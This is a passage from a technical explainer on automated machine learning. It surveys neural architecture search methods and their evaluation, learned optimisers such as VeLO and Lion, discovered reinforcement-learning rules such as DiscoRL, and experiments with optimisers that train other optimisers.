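| The same, with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet | 7.0 million | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, larger | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet, later version | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

The best searched network narrowly beat the larger DenseNet, but Zoph and Le had added the extra filters by hand and tuned the learning rate and other settings after the search. At an equal size of seven million weights, the searched network came close to DenseNet, which experts had designed, but made more errors.

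A second search designed a recurrent cell for predicting words in the Penn Treebank, choosing from about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possibilities. The cell reached a perplexity of 64.0 with 25 million weights and 62.4 with 54 million, against a previous best of 66.0. It lost its lead once Melis and colleagues tuned an LSTM in the same way. When Zoph and Le put the cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything, the BLEU score rose by 0.5. They also found that the controller did better than random search on the word-prediction task, both in its single best cell and in the average of its top cells.

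### NASNet and the repeated cell

Good hand-designed image networks usually repeat the same group of layers many times. Zoph and colleagues therefore had the controller design only two small cells, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves its height and width. People decided how to stack the cells. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each input from a list of 13, and a way to combine the results. That makes 50 choices for the two cells. White and colleagues put the number of possible architectures at $10^{35}$.

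Since a cell can be stacked any number of times, the search could run on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the cells it found could then be used in a network for ImageNet. The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network, with 28% less computation. An unpublished hand-designed network had also reached 82.7%, but with much more computation.

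On CIFAR-10, a large NASNet had an error of 2.40%, against 2.56% for a hand-designed network of about the same size. Both used cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Cutout alone lowered the error of a smaller NASNet from 3.41% to 2.65%, a drop nearly five times the difference between the two larger networks. Zoph and colleagues also found random search only slightly worse than the controller, which they took as a sign that their search space was well constructed.

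The controller selected from 13 operations that people had collected from the research literature, and arranged them inside a layout that people had fixed. News outlets reported this in 2017 with headlines that Google's AI had built its own AI.

### Evolution in place of the controller

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) used NASNet's cells but replaced the controller with evolution. The program draws a few architectures from a population, copies the best of them with a small mutation, and trains the copy. It then removes the oldest member of the population, however well it scored. A design therefore persists only if its descendants also score well, so one lucky training run isn't enough to keep it in the population.

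"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search under controlled conditions. Evolution was somewhat faster than reinforcement learning, especially early in the search, and the final networks from the two methods were equally good. The reinforcement learning controller, which learned from its earlier proposals, thus had no advantage over simple mutation and selection. An enlarged version of the evolved network, AmoebaNet, set a record on ImageNet.

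### Sharing weights between candidates

These searches trained thousands of networks and discarded their weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps the weights. It treats every candidate as part of one large graph, so a 3×3 convolution at a given place has the same weights in every architecture that uses it. To score a candidate, the program switches on the relevant part of the graph and runs it on validation data. An ENAS search took about half a GPU-day. SMASH's hypernetwork similarly avoids training each candidate.

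The scores are less reliable than those from separate training. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that shared weights prevent any single architecture from reaching its best performance, and that the process is not guaranteed to converge. Suppose architecture A works best with a weight of 1 and architecture B with a weight of 3. Shared training may settle near 2, and the architecture that performs better at that weight will score higher, even if the other would be more accurate when each is trained separately.

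### DARTS

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, dropped the controller and searched by gradient descent. During the search, each connection in a cell applies all the candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of operations and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable score for operation $o$. The fraction turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A small change in a score changes the output slightly, so the program can calculate a gradient for the architecture.

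Suppose two operations, A and B, turn the current input into 2 and 6, and the right output is 3. With both scores at 0, the shares are equal, the output is 4 and the squared error is 1. The gradient is −2 for A's score and +2 for B's. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the scores to 0.2 and −0.2, which gives A a share of about 60%. The output drops to 3.61 and the error to 0.37. Further steps move the shares toward 75% and 25%, where the error is zero.

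At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares and deletes the rest. In this example it would keep only A, which outputs 2 and has an error of 1, as large as at the start. The search optimised the mixture of operations rather than the network that remains. Liu and colleagues then train that network from new random weights, which may remove this error.

The program alternates between adjusting the architecture scores to lower the validation loss and adjusting the network's weights to lower the training loss. In the more accurate version, each architecture step also estimates how the weights would change after one training step. This estimate lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.76%. When Liu and colleagues adjusted scores and weights together on all the data, the error rose to 3.56%, worse than choosing an architecture at random. The scores had probably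 overfitted, as settings do when an outer loop tunes them to lower the training loss.

*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) documents cases in other search spaces where DARTS also selected poor cells, often dominated by connections that pass their input along unchanged.

### Search cost and accuracy

The table compares networks of about three million weights on CIFAR-10, except ENAS, which has 4.6 million. All used cutout. The compute figures are rough because the researchers used different GPUs.

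| Method | How it searches | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent, shared weights | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random choice | Best of 24 architectures | 4 | 3.29% |

The compute required fell by a factor of several hundred with little loss of accuracy. Part of the remaining difference in accuracy came from how the networks were trained. When Liu and colleagues trained the older cells with their own code, the error was 2.83% for NASNet-A and 3.12% for AmoebaNet-A, which is related to the version in the table.

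The cells DARTS found did less well on datasets other than the ones used in the search. On ImageNet, under a limit on computation meant for phones, its cell had an error of 26.7%, compared with 26.0% for NASNet-A, 24.3% for the best AmoebaNet and 26.3% for ShuffleNet, a hand-designed network. DARTS also designed a recurrent cell that reached a perplexity of 55.7 on the Penn Treebank, better than the tuned LSTM's 58.3 (lower is better). On Wikitext-2 the LSTM did better, with 65.9 to the cell's 69.6. Zoph and Le's cell had shown the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Penn Treebank is too small to search on if the resulting cell has to work on other data.

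### Random search as a competitor

The random baselines in these papers were weak. The ENAS paper had tested a single random architecture, and Liu and colleagues had tested 24 for images and 8 for text. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search the same search space as DARTS and about as much computing time. One version used early stopping, a form of successive halving, and tried more than 700 image architectures. The other trained a set of shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, then used them to score thousands more.

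| Method | GPU-days (images) | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search, shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search, early stopping | 9 | 3.03% | 56.4 |

Random search with shared weights came within a tenth of a percentage point of DARTS on images and did slightly better on text. A second run on text gave a perplexity of 56.5, so that advantage was not robust. On images, six runs of random search averaged 2.92% error, so DARTS may well have a small real lead there. Li and Talwalkar had also tried several settings for their random search, and its chosen image network had 4.3 million weights, against 3.3 million for DARTS. Even so, gradient-based search improved on random search by much less than the earlier comparison of 2.76% with 3.29% suggested.

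Li and Talwalkar also showed that short trials can be unreliable. They trained four DARTS cells from scratch, and the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600. None of the 12 architecture search papers they reviewed from leading conferences came with enough code, settings and random seeds to reproduce its results exactly.

### How much of the gain came from the search

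*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), by Antoine Yang and colleagues, covers eight search methods on five datasets. The researchers compared each method's result with the average of randomly drawn architectures from the same search space, trained in the same way:

$$\text{relative improvement} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy after search} - \text{average random accuracy}}{\text{average random accuracy}}$$

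Many search methods struggled to beat the average accuracy of random architectures. If a search reaches 97.2% and random architectures average 97.0%, the search has added only 0.2 percentage points, even if 97.2% is a large improvement over an older network. In the DARTS search space, most architectures had similar accuracy, and training tricks affected the results more than the choice of operations did. The hand-designed arrangement of the cells also mattered more than the design the search found for the inside of each cell.

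NAS-Bench-101, a 2019 dataset, let researchers study search methods without training networks for each search. Its cells have at most seven nodes and nine connections, with three operations to choose from, according to *FreeREA* (2022). This gives 423,624 distinct architectures. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) says the benchmark's designers trained each one on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, with three repeats, for a total of more than five million trained networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computing time at 120 years on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Because a search can now look up each result in a table, researchers can repeat it hundreds of times and measure how much its results vary by chance.

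The table supports some of the defenders' case. Chris Ying and the benchmark's other designers found that evolution and Bayesian optimisation beat random search over long runs. The best cell reached about 94.3% accuracy, roughly a percentage point higher than a cell copied from a standard hand-designed network.

Gabriel Bender and colleagues answered the critics more directly in 2020 by comparing random search with a weight-sharing method on progressively larger search spaces for image classification and object detection. The method's advantage over random search varied with the problem, but it was substantial on some large, realistic tasks. This fits the earlier findings, because random search does well when people have already removed the bad options, which leaves little room for a better search method to improve the result. According to White and colleagues, a narrow space makes good architectures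 easy to find, while a broad one takes longer to search but leaves room for new designs.

### EfficientNet

EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced in 2019, became one of the most widely used products of architecture search. They searched for a small network with a reward that combines accuracy with the number of operations:

$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{target}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

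If a network needs twice the target number of operations, the search multiplies its accuracy by 0.95 to calculate its reward. Such a network must be about 80% accurate to get the same reward as a 76% accurate network at the target.

Tan and Le then enlarged the small network using a scaling rule they devised. Each step makes the network 1.2 times as deep and 1.1 times as wide, and raises the image resolution by a factor of 1.15. Computation grows with the depth and with the squares of the other two, so one step multiplies it by $1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.9$. The largest version was about 84.3% accurate on ImageNet with 66 million weights, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet with more than eight times as many weights. The scaling rule also improved older hand-designed networks, so the search accounts for only part of this result.

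The lead over hand-designed networks shrank when researchers updated those networks. In 2021 Irwan Bello and colleagues took ResNet, a hand-designed network from 2015, and raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only the training. With small changes to the layout and a different scaling rule, their ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets while running 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs. EfficientNets needed fewer operations, but that is a poor guide to speed on such chips.

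### Searching for a better transformer

David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolutionary search to the transformer in 2019. The search started from the standard design and stopped training weak candidates early. At small sizes, the resulting Evolved Transformer was clearly better than the original at translating English into German. It led by 0.7 BLEU with about seven million weights, and a larger version matched the original's large version with 38% fewer weights.

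The gain didn't carry over well to other settings. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues implemented dozens of published changes to the transformer, including this one, in the same codebase and tested them on the same tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement.

So and colleagues found Primer in 2021 by searching over lower-level operations, such as multiplying and adding arrays. Most of its gain came from two simple changes. One adds a small convolution inside the attention layers. The other squares the output of each ReLU neuron, the kind in the first section's two-weight network, so that $\max(0, z)$ becomes $\max(0, z)^2$. The researchers report that Primer needed about a quarter of the Transformer's training compute at 500 million weights, and about a third to match its performance on language tasks at 1.9 billion.

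The squared function is still in use. NVIDIA chose it for Nemotron-4, a 2024 language model with 340 billion weights. That model is far larger than those in the original tests, but NVIDIA published no matched comparison, so its choice doesn't show how much the function helps at that scale. The function is a one-line formula, which engineers could copy much more easily than a whole evolved layout.

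### The disputed energy estimate

The search for the Evolved Transformer became a standard example of AI's environmental impact. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that it had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times lower.

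Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the program trained full-sized models throughout, but it used a smaller version for most of the search, which accounts for a factor of about 19. Google's chips and data centre were also more efficient than the averages Strubell's team had used, which adds a factor of nearly five. Patterson's co-authors included all three designers of the Evolved Transformer, who had an interest in a low figure but also had access to the records. Both figures cover the whole search, which happens once, though press reports often presented the higher one as the figure for training a single language model.

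### Searching from a trained model, 2025 and 2026

Training thousands of large language models from scratch would be far too expensive. Much recent work therefore starts from a trained model and searches for a faster version, apart from systems in which a language model proposes the architectures. The search usually targets attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others. With full attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sliding-window attention compares only nearby tokens, while linear attention condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Both are faster, but they can lose details from much earlier in the text.

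NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron, from 2025, mixes these types. *Super Apriel* (2026) summarises the search method, which starts from a trained model with full attention, freezes the large weight matrices outside attention, and selects the kind of attention for each layer. Because 28 layers and three kinds give about 23 trillion arrangements, the program uses beam search, which extends a few of the most promising partial arrangements at a time. NVIDIA's researchers also designed a new linear-attention block by hand and tuned its dimensions for speed on actual hardware. They report that the version with two billion weights matched or beat leading models of similar size and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast. The largest speedups occur with very long texts, where full attention is slowest.

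*Super Apriel* trains several kinds of attention for every layer in parallel, with the original model as the teacher. A fitted formula then predicts the quality of any arrangement of these across the layers, and an exact search finds the one with the highest predicted quality at a given speed. The model can therefore run at several speeds from one set of stored weights.

*DASH* (2026) returns to DARTS's weighted mixtures for the same problem, and according to its title the search takes minutes on a single GPU. Its models retrieved information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron models and were competitive on general tests. The released models were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show that the gradient-based search itself is better.

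In image models, a mixed design can recover part of the accuracy that faster attention loses. *JetViT* (2026) reports a test in which a model labels each region of a picture, with a score that measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions:

| Attention | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Full | 68.74 |
| Linear only | 61.48 |
| Window only | 65.14 |
| Searched mixture of linear and window | 66.43 |

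The mixture beats both of its components, but it closes only about a third of the gap between window attention and full attention. The table includes no randomly chosen mixture, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the search rather than from mixing itself.

Hardware-aware search is also used for production models. The program measures or predicts how fast each option runs on the target chip, and either includes that speed in the score or requires a minimum speed. NVIDIA's Puzzle, for example, tested alternative versions of each layer in Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-weight language model, and chose a combination that fits on one GPU. The resulting model has 51 billion weights and is about 2.2 times as fast, and NVIDIA reports that it keeps over 98% of the original's benchmark accuracy. People still set the speed target, supply the trained model and decide which alternatives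 to test. Dong, Kedziora and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Deep Learning*, stress that designing a network is only one stage of the work, along with defining the problem, preparing the data, and deploying and maintaining the result.

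## Learned optimisers and discovered learning rules, from 2016

Architecture search changes the network but trains every candidate with the same hand-written update rule. Since 2016, researchers have also searched for better update rules for ordinary deep learning. Adaptive HyperNEAT had already evolved learning rules for tiny networks that navigated mazes. A better rule could speed up the training of almost any network, including the networks used to search for better rules. But scoring a rule takes at least one whole training run, and a rule that works on one network may fail on another, so the search has to average each rule's score over runs on many tasks.

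### A network that computes the update

Gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ by a fixed formula:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

In the two-weight network, the gradient for $a$ was −8 and the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.05, so the formula raised $a$ by 0.4. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the formula with a small network $m$:

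$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t, \qquad (g_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m(\nabla_t,\, h_t;\, \phi)$$

The network $m$, with weights $\phi$, receives the current gradient $\nabla_t$ and its state $h_t$, and outputs the change $g_t$ and a new state. The state lets the update depend on earlier gradients. For example, the state could be the current gradient plus half the previous state. The second gradient for $a$ is −4.03, so the state would be −4.03 − 4 = −8.03, and $a$ would rise by 0.40 in the second step instead of 0.20. Engineers call this momentum and usually build it in by hand, but $m$ can learn something similar.

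The outer loop trains $\phi$ to lower the learner's loss, summed over all $T$ steps of an inner run and averaged over many training problems $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\right]$$

Suppose $m$ has no state and only one weight, so that $g_t = -\phi \nabla_t$. On the two-weight network, two values of $\phi$ give:

| $\phi$ | Loss after step 1 | Loss after step 2 | Sum |
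|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | under 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Raising $\phi$ halves the sum, so the outer loop would raise $\phi$. If only the final loss counted, 0.05 would be better. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the sum because they trained the optimiser on 20-step pieces of each run, and the final loss alone would have given no gradient for the earlier pieces.

Their $m$ was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. It updated each of the learner's weights separately, with the same $\phi$ but a different state for each, so the same optimiser could train networks of different sizes. They trained $\phi$ with Adam, the hand-designed rule that AdamW is based on, and chose Adam's learning rate by random search.

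On MNIST, the learned optimiser trained a network with 20 hidden units faster than Adam and three other standard rules, each with a tuned learning rate. It had learned on runs of 100 steps but still outperformed the other rules over 200. It also worked on a network with 40 hidden units and on one with a second hidden layer. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the neurons' smooth S-shaped function with ReLU, the function used in the two-weight network, the optimiser failed.

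### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem by training on far more tasks. A program generated each task by randomly choosing a type of network, a layout, a dataset and a loss. The network types included image networks, language models and other learned optimisers.

VeLO is a hypernetwork. For each weight matrix in the learner, an LSTM reads summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of training completed, and outputs the weights of a tiny network with four neurons per layer. This tiny network computes the change to each weight in the matrix. Because only the tiny network runs for every weight, most of the calculation happens just once per matrix.

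The outer loop scored VeLO by the learner's final training loss. It updated $\phi$ using evolution strategies, which make random changes to $\phi$, train learners with the changed versions, and shift $\phi$ towards the changes that gave lower losses. It did not calculate the gradient through thousands of training steps, because the result can change wildly after a tiny change in $\phi$. Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months.

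Metz and colleagues ran VeLO for 10,000 steps on each of 83 small tasks and counted how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, one run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 configurations of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam.

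These tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on, and each took less than an hour on one chip. A fourfold speedup then saves at most 45 minutes, so VeLO would need about four million such runs to save as much computing time as its training took. The same speedup on large models would save that much time in fewer runs, but VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with eight billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed rule. It also needs about twice as much memory as Adam.

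VeLO learned some techniques that its designers had not programmed into it. For example, it raised its step sizes early in training and lowered them towards the end, a schedule that engineers usually set by hand.

### An independent test of VeLO

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed rules, which ran with default settings, on four larger tasks from a public benchmark: classifying photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting properties of molecules. For each task, the researchers set a target based on the best rule's result and measured how long each rule took to reach it. A score of 1 means a rule was the fastest on all four tasks.

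| Optimiser | Training target | Validation target |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adam reached all four training targets and VeLO reached only one, although VeLO had been trained to lower the training loss. The original claim of a fourfold speedup therefore did not hold on these tasks. On validation data, VeLO reached three targets and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO did better there partly because its slower steps stopped it from overfitting. On the photographs, VeLO classified 72.9% of the validation examples correctly, against 71.4% for NAdamW, but a run with tuned hyperparameters reached 77.5%.

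They also dispute the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters, because a user must specify the number of training steps in advance. When given the full number, VeLO missed the training target for advertisements but reached the one for molecules. When given 75% of that number, the results were reversed. This requirement is not a special disadvantage of VeLO, since Adam's learning-rate schedule in this test also needed an expected number of steps.

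### Learned optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Later work has greatly reduced the computation needed to train such optimisers. In 2024 Benjamin Thérien and colleagues trained learned optimisers for less than 250 GPU-hours each. They rescaled the updates according to the width of the learner's layers, which let the optimisers often match or beat VeLO on wide networks. In 2025 Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues introduced Celo, which they trained for 24 GPU-hours, and reported that it outperformed tuned hand-designed rules on a varied set of new tasks. An optimiser trained for that long reduces total computation once its use has saved about 24 GPU-hours.

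Neither result has changed how companies train large models. Published recipes for large language models still rely on hand-designed rules, mainly AdamW. Muon, its strongest recent competitor, was also designed by hand, and Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2 in 2025. A learned optimiser is risky for a training run that costs millions of dollars, because the run is far larger than anything the optimiser was trained on and engineers have little idea why the optimiser makes a particular update.

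### AutoML-Zero

An alternative is to search for the rule as a short program, which people can read and copy. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) went further and searched for the whole learning algorithm, including the model. Each candidate has three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the answer. Each part is a list of basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. A very simple candidate could be:

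1. prediction = weight × input
2. error = answer − prediction
3. change = error × 0.1
4. change = change × input
5. weight = weight + change

With a weight of 1, an input of 2 and an answer of 3, the error is 1, and the program raises the weight by 0.2 to 1.2. Gradient descent on the squared error with a learning rate of 0.05 would make the same change, although the program contains no explicit gradient calculation.

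Such programs are rare. If each of the five lines could be any of 1,000 instructions, there would be $10^{15}$ programs, and most would learn nothing. AutoML-Zero evolves programs by adding, deleting and changing instructions, and removes the oldest program in the population at each step, as the search for AmoebaNet did. Starting from empty programs, it found small neural networks trained by gradient descent. The data for this experiment came from other small networks with random weights, so a network was the natural solution.

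In a second set of tasks, the programs had to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. The best program classified about 84% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 78% for a linear model. It added noise to its inputs, normalised its gradients and averaged its weights over time, all known techniques. When the researchers started from an existing algorithm, evolution adapted it to the problem, adding an operation similar to dropout when there was little training data and a learning rate that fell over time when training had to be fast.

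These models were far smaller than modern networks. People also chose the three-part structure, the operations and the tasks, and the evolutionary search followed fixed rules.

### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) restricted the search to the update rule and started from AdamW instead of an empty program. It used evolution with repeated restarts, and its designers removed redundant instructions from the winning program to get a short rule, Lion (Evolved Sign Momentum). *Grams* (2024) and *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) write out its parts, which together give:

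$$u_t = \text{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t\big)$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_{t-1})$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Typical values are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.99 for $\beta_2$.

The sign function keeps only the direction of each weight's change. In the first step on the two-weight network, multiplying the gradients of −8 and −4 by 0.1 gives −0.8 and −0.4, which both have the sign −1. With a learning rate of 0.05 and no weight decay, Lion raises both weights by 0.05, while gradient descent raises $a$ by 0.4 and $b$ by 0.2.

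Lion stores one running average per weight and Adam stores two. For a model with seven billion weights, at four bytes per number, this saves 28 gigabytes of memory. But Lion's steps don't shrink as a weight approaches its best value. A step of 0.05 overshoots a value 0.02 away, so the learning rate has to fall during training. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* describes a variant, RLion, that replaces Lion's sign function with a smoother one for this reason.

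*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* reports that Lion needed up to 2.3 times less compute than Adam to train diffusion models, which generate images. On language models, Lion performed similarly to Adam or better. Its advantage grew with the number of examples per step, and in some settings it was small or not statistically significant. Google also used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

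Later comparisons on language models found that Lion had little or no speed advantage. In 2023 Jean Kaddour and colleagues gave each rule a fixed computing budget and found that Lion's gains disappeared against a baseline whose learning rate fell fully to its minimum within that budget. In 2024 Rosie Zhao and colleagues tuned Adam, Lion and several other rules and found that all except plain gradient descent performed about equally well. The 2025 comparison by Wen, Hall and colleagues, which included Lion, found that careful tuning of AdamW shrank the claimed speedups of newer rules. Lion still uses less memory, because that advantage doesn't depend on tuning.

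*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a separate evolutionary search also produced sign-based updates, combined with parts of Adam, and presents this as independent support for Lion's approach. The support is limited because the search space already included the sign operation and each training run lasted only 500 steps.

### DiscoRL

A learning rule for reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust how likely the agent is to repeat earlier actions. Most hand-designed rules train the agent to predict its future reward. Suppose the agent predicts 5, takes an action that earns a reward of 1, and then predicts 6 for the rest of the game. The new target for the first prediction is 1 + 6 = 7, so the rule raises that prediction and makes the action more likely. Researchers designed both what the agent predicts and how the rule updates the prediction.

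*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used an outer loop to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The resulting rule used its own alternative to predicted reward. It was trained only on toy environments but achieved what Oh and colleagues describe as non-trivial performance on Atari games.

DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, applies the idea on a much larger scale:

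1. For each situation, the agent outputs a policy, meaning a probability for every action, and two sets of predictions. One set describes the situation and the other each possible action. Nobody specifies what these numbers mean.
2. The agent plays. A second network, which serves as the learning rule, reads a stretch of play, including the rewards and the agent's outputs, and produces a target for the policy and for each prediction.
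3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards the targets.
4. After several such updates, the outer loop estimates how the agent's reward depends on the rule network's weights and adjusts them to increase it.

In simplified form, the agent's loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat{y}, y_\theta) + D(\hat{z}, z_\theta)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $y_\theta$ and $z_\theta$ are the two sets of predictions, the hats mark the targets, and $D$ measures the difference. If the agent turns left with probability 0.5 and the target is 0.7, the update raises the probability. A hand-designed rule would calculate that target with a formula. The agent also learns a conventional prediction of each action's future reward, so the rule doesn't replace human design entirely.

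The first version, Disco57, trained on 57 Atari games. Many agents learned in parallel, and, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), the program replaced each one after 20 to 200 million steps of play. *GREMLIN* puts the training behind the best version of the rule at about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all. The per-game figure is three times the length of a 200-million-step training run for one agent on one game.

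On those Atari games, agents trained with Disco57 outperformed agents trained with any of the existing rules in the comparison. Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, is a fairer test because none of its games were used to discover Disco57. Disco57 also outperformed the published methods there, including PPO, one of the most widely used hand-designed rules, and MuZero, which plans ahead. The systems also differ in their networks and in how they choose actions, so the learning rule may not explain the whole difference, but it clearly works beyond Atari.

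A second version, Disco103, was trained on 103 environments, including Procgen. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) summarises its results as matching or beating human-designed rules on Atari, Procgen and Crafter, a small survival game. Of the three, only Crafter was not used in training. The paper also compares Disco103 with a hand-designed rule and a learned optimiser in cooperative games, which are harder because each agent's teammate is also learning, so the right response keeps changing.

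Both versions of the rule are fixed once discovery ends, so an agent that learns with Disco57 does not improve the rule. People also designed the gradient methods used in the outer loop that produced it. *GREMLIN* repeats the discovery procedure in randomly generated environments with less than one hundredth of the steps, but it also freezes the finished rule before testing it.

### Optimisers that train optimisers

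A learned optimiser is a neural network, so another learned optimiser can train it. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), two years before VeLO. They first trained an optimiser with Adam on about 6,000 tasks, then froze it and used it in place of Adam to train new optimisers from random weights.

For the first 10,000 outer steps, the new optimisers improved about as fast when trained by the frozen learned optimiser as when trained by hand-tuned Adam. With further training by the frozen optimiser they got worse, probably because it had learned on runs of 10,000 steps. Metz and colleagues compare the result to a compiler becoming able to compile itself. A compiler that can do this is not necessarily a better compiler, and the learned optimiser had no clear advantage over Adam. The experiment stopped after one generation, so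 it did not test whether the new optimisers would train their successors any better.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam completely. They started with ten optimisers with random weights and let them train one another:

1. The program assigns each optimiser another member of the population as its trainer.
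2. The trainer updates the optimiser's weights, using estimates of how changes to them affect the loss on a wide range of tasks.
3. About every three hours, the program compares two optimisers on 100 tasks. It copies the better one's weights over the other's, along with its choice of trainer.
4. Half the time it then picks a different trainer at random, and the process continues.

At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, because the optimisers training them also performed poorly. After several days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. Their training then sped up, and they eventually outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task. The run took ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours.

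This is the clearest case among learned optimisers of gains that contribute to further gains, because the program uses the improved optimisers as trainers. Luo and colleagues require that what a system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and the acceleration suggests that this happened. A direct test would continue the run twice from the same point, once with improving trainers and once with frozen ones. Metz and colleagues don't report this test, so they can't say how much of the later progress came from better trainers. They also tested the optimisers on the kinds of tasks used in training, which favours the learned optimisers over Adam.

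The population-based method in step 3 still selected which optimisers survived, and people had written that method, the tasks and the measure of success. Without selection, an optimiser that trained others poorly could have kept making them worse.

In 2022 Metz and colleagues used the finished VeLO, without a population, to train other learned optimisers. It matched or beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on several small ones, though it diverged on one. They then used VeLO to train a new network of its own design, in the full set-up that had produced it, with a cluster of about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but training diverged after about 500 steps. When they switched to the 2020 design, VeLO kept improving it over three days. They concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach". VeLO's training tasks had included learned optimisers, but training a full-sized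 one was still too different from those tasks.

### A weight matrix that rewrites itself

All of these systems keep the optimiser separate from the network it is changing at that moment. Schmidhuber's 1993 proposal put both in one weight matrix but changed only one weight per step. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a faster version that changes many weights at once. For each input $x_t$, the matrix $W_{t-1}$ produces an output $y_t$ and three further items that control its own change:

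$$y_t,\, k_t,\, q_t,\, \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}\phi(q_t) - W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

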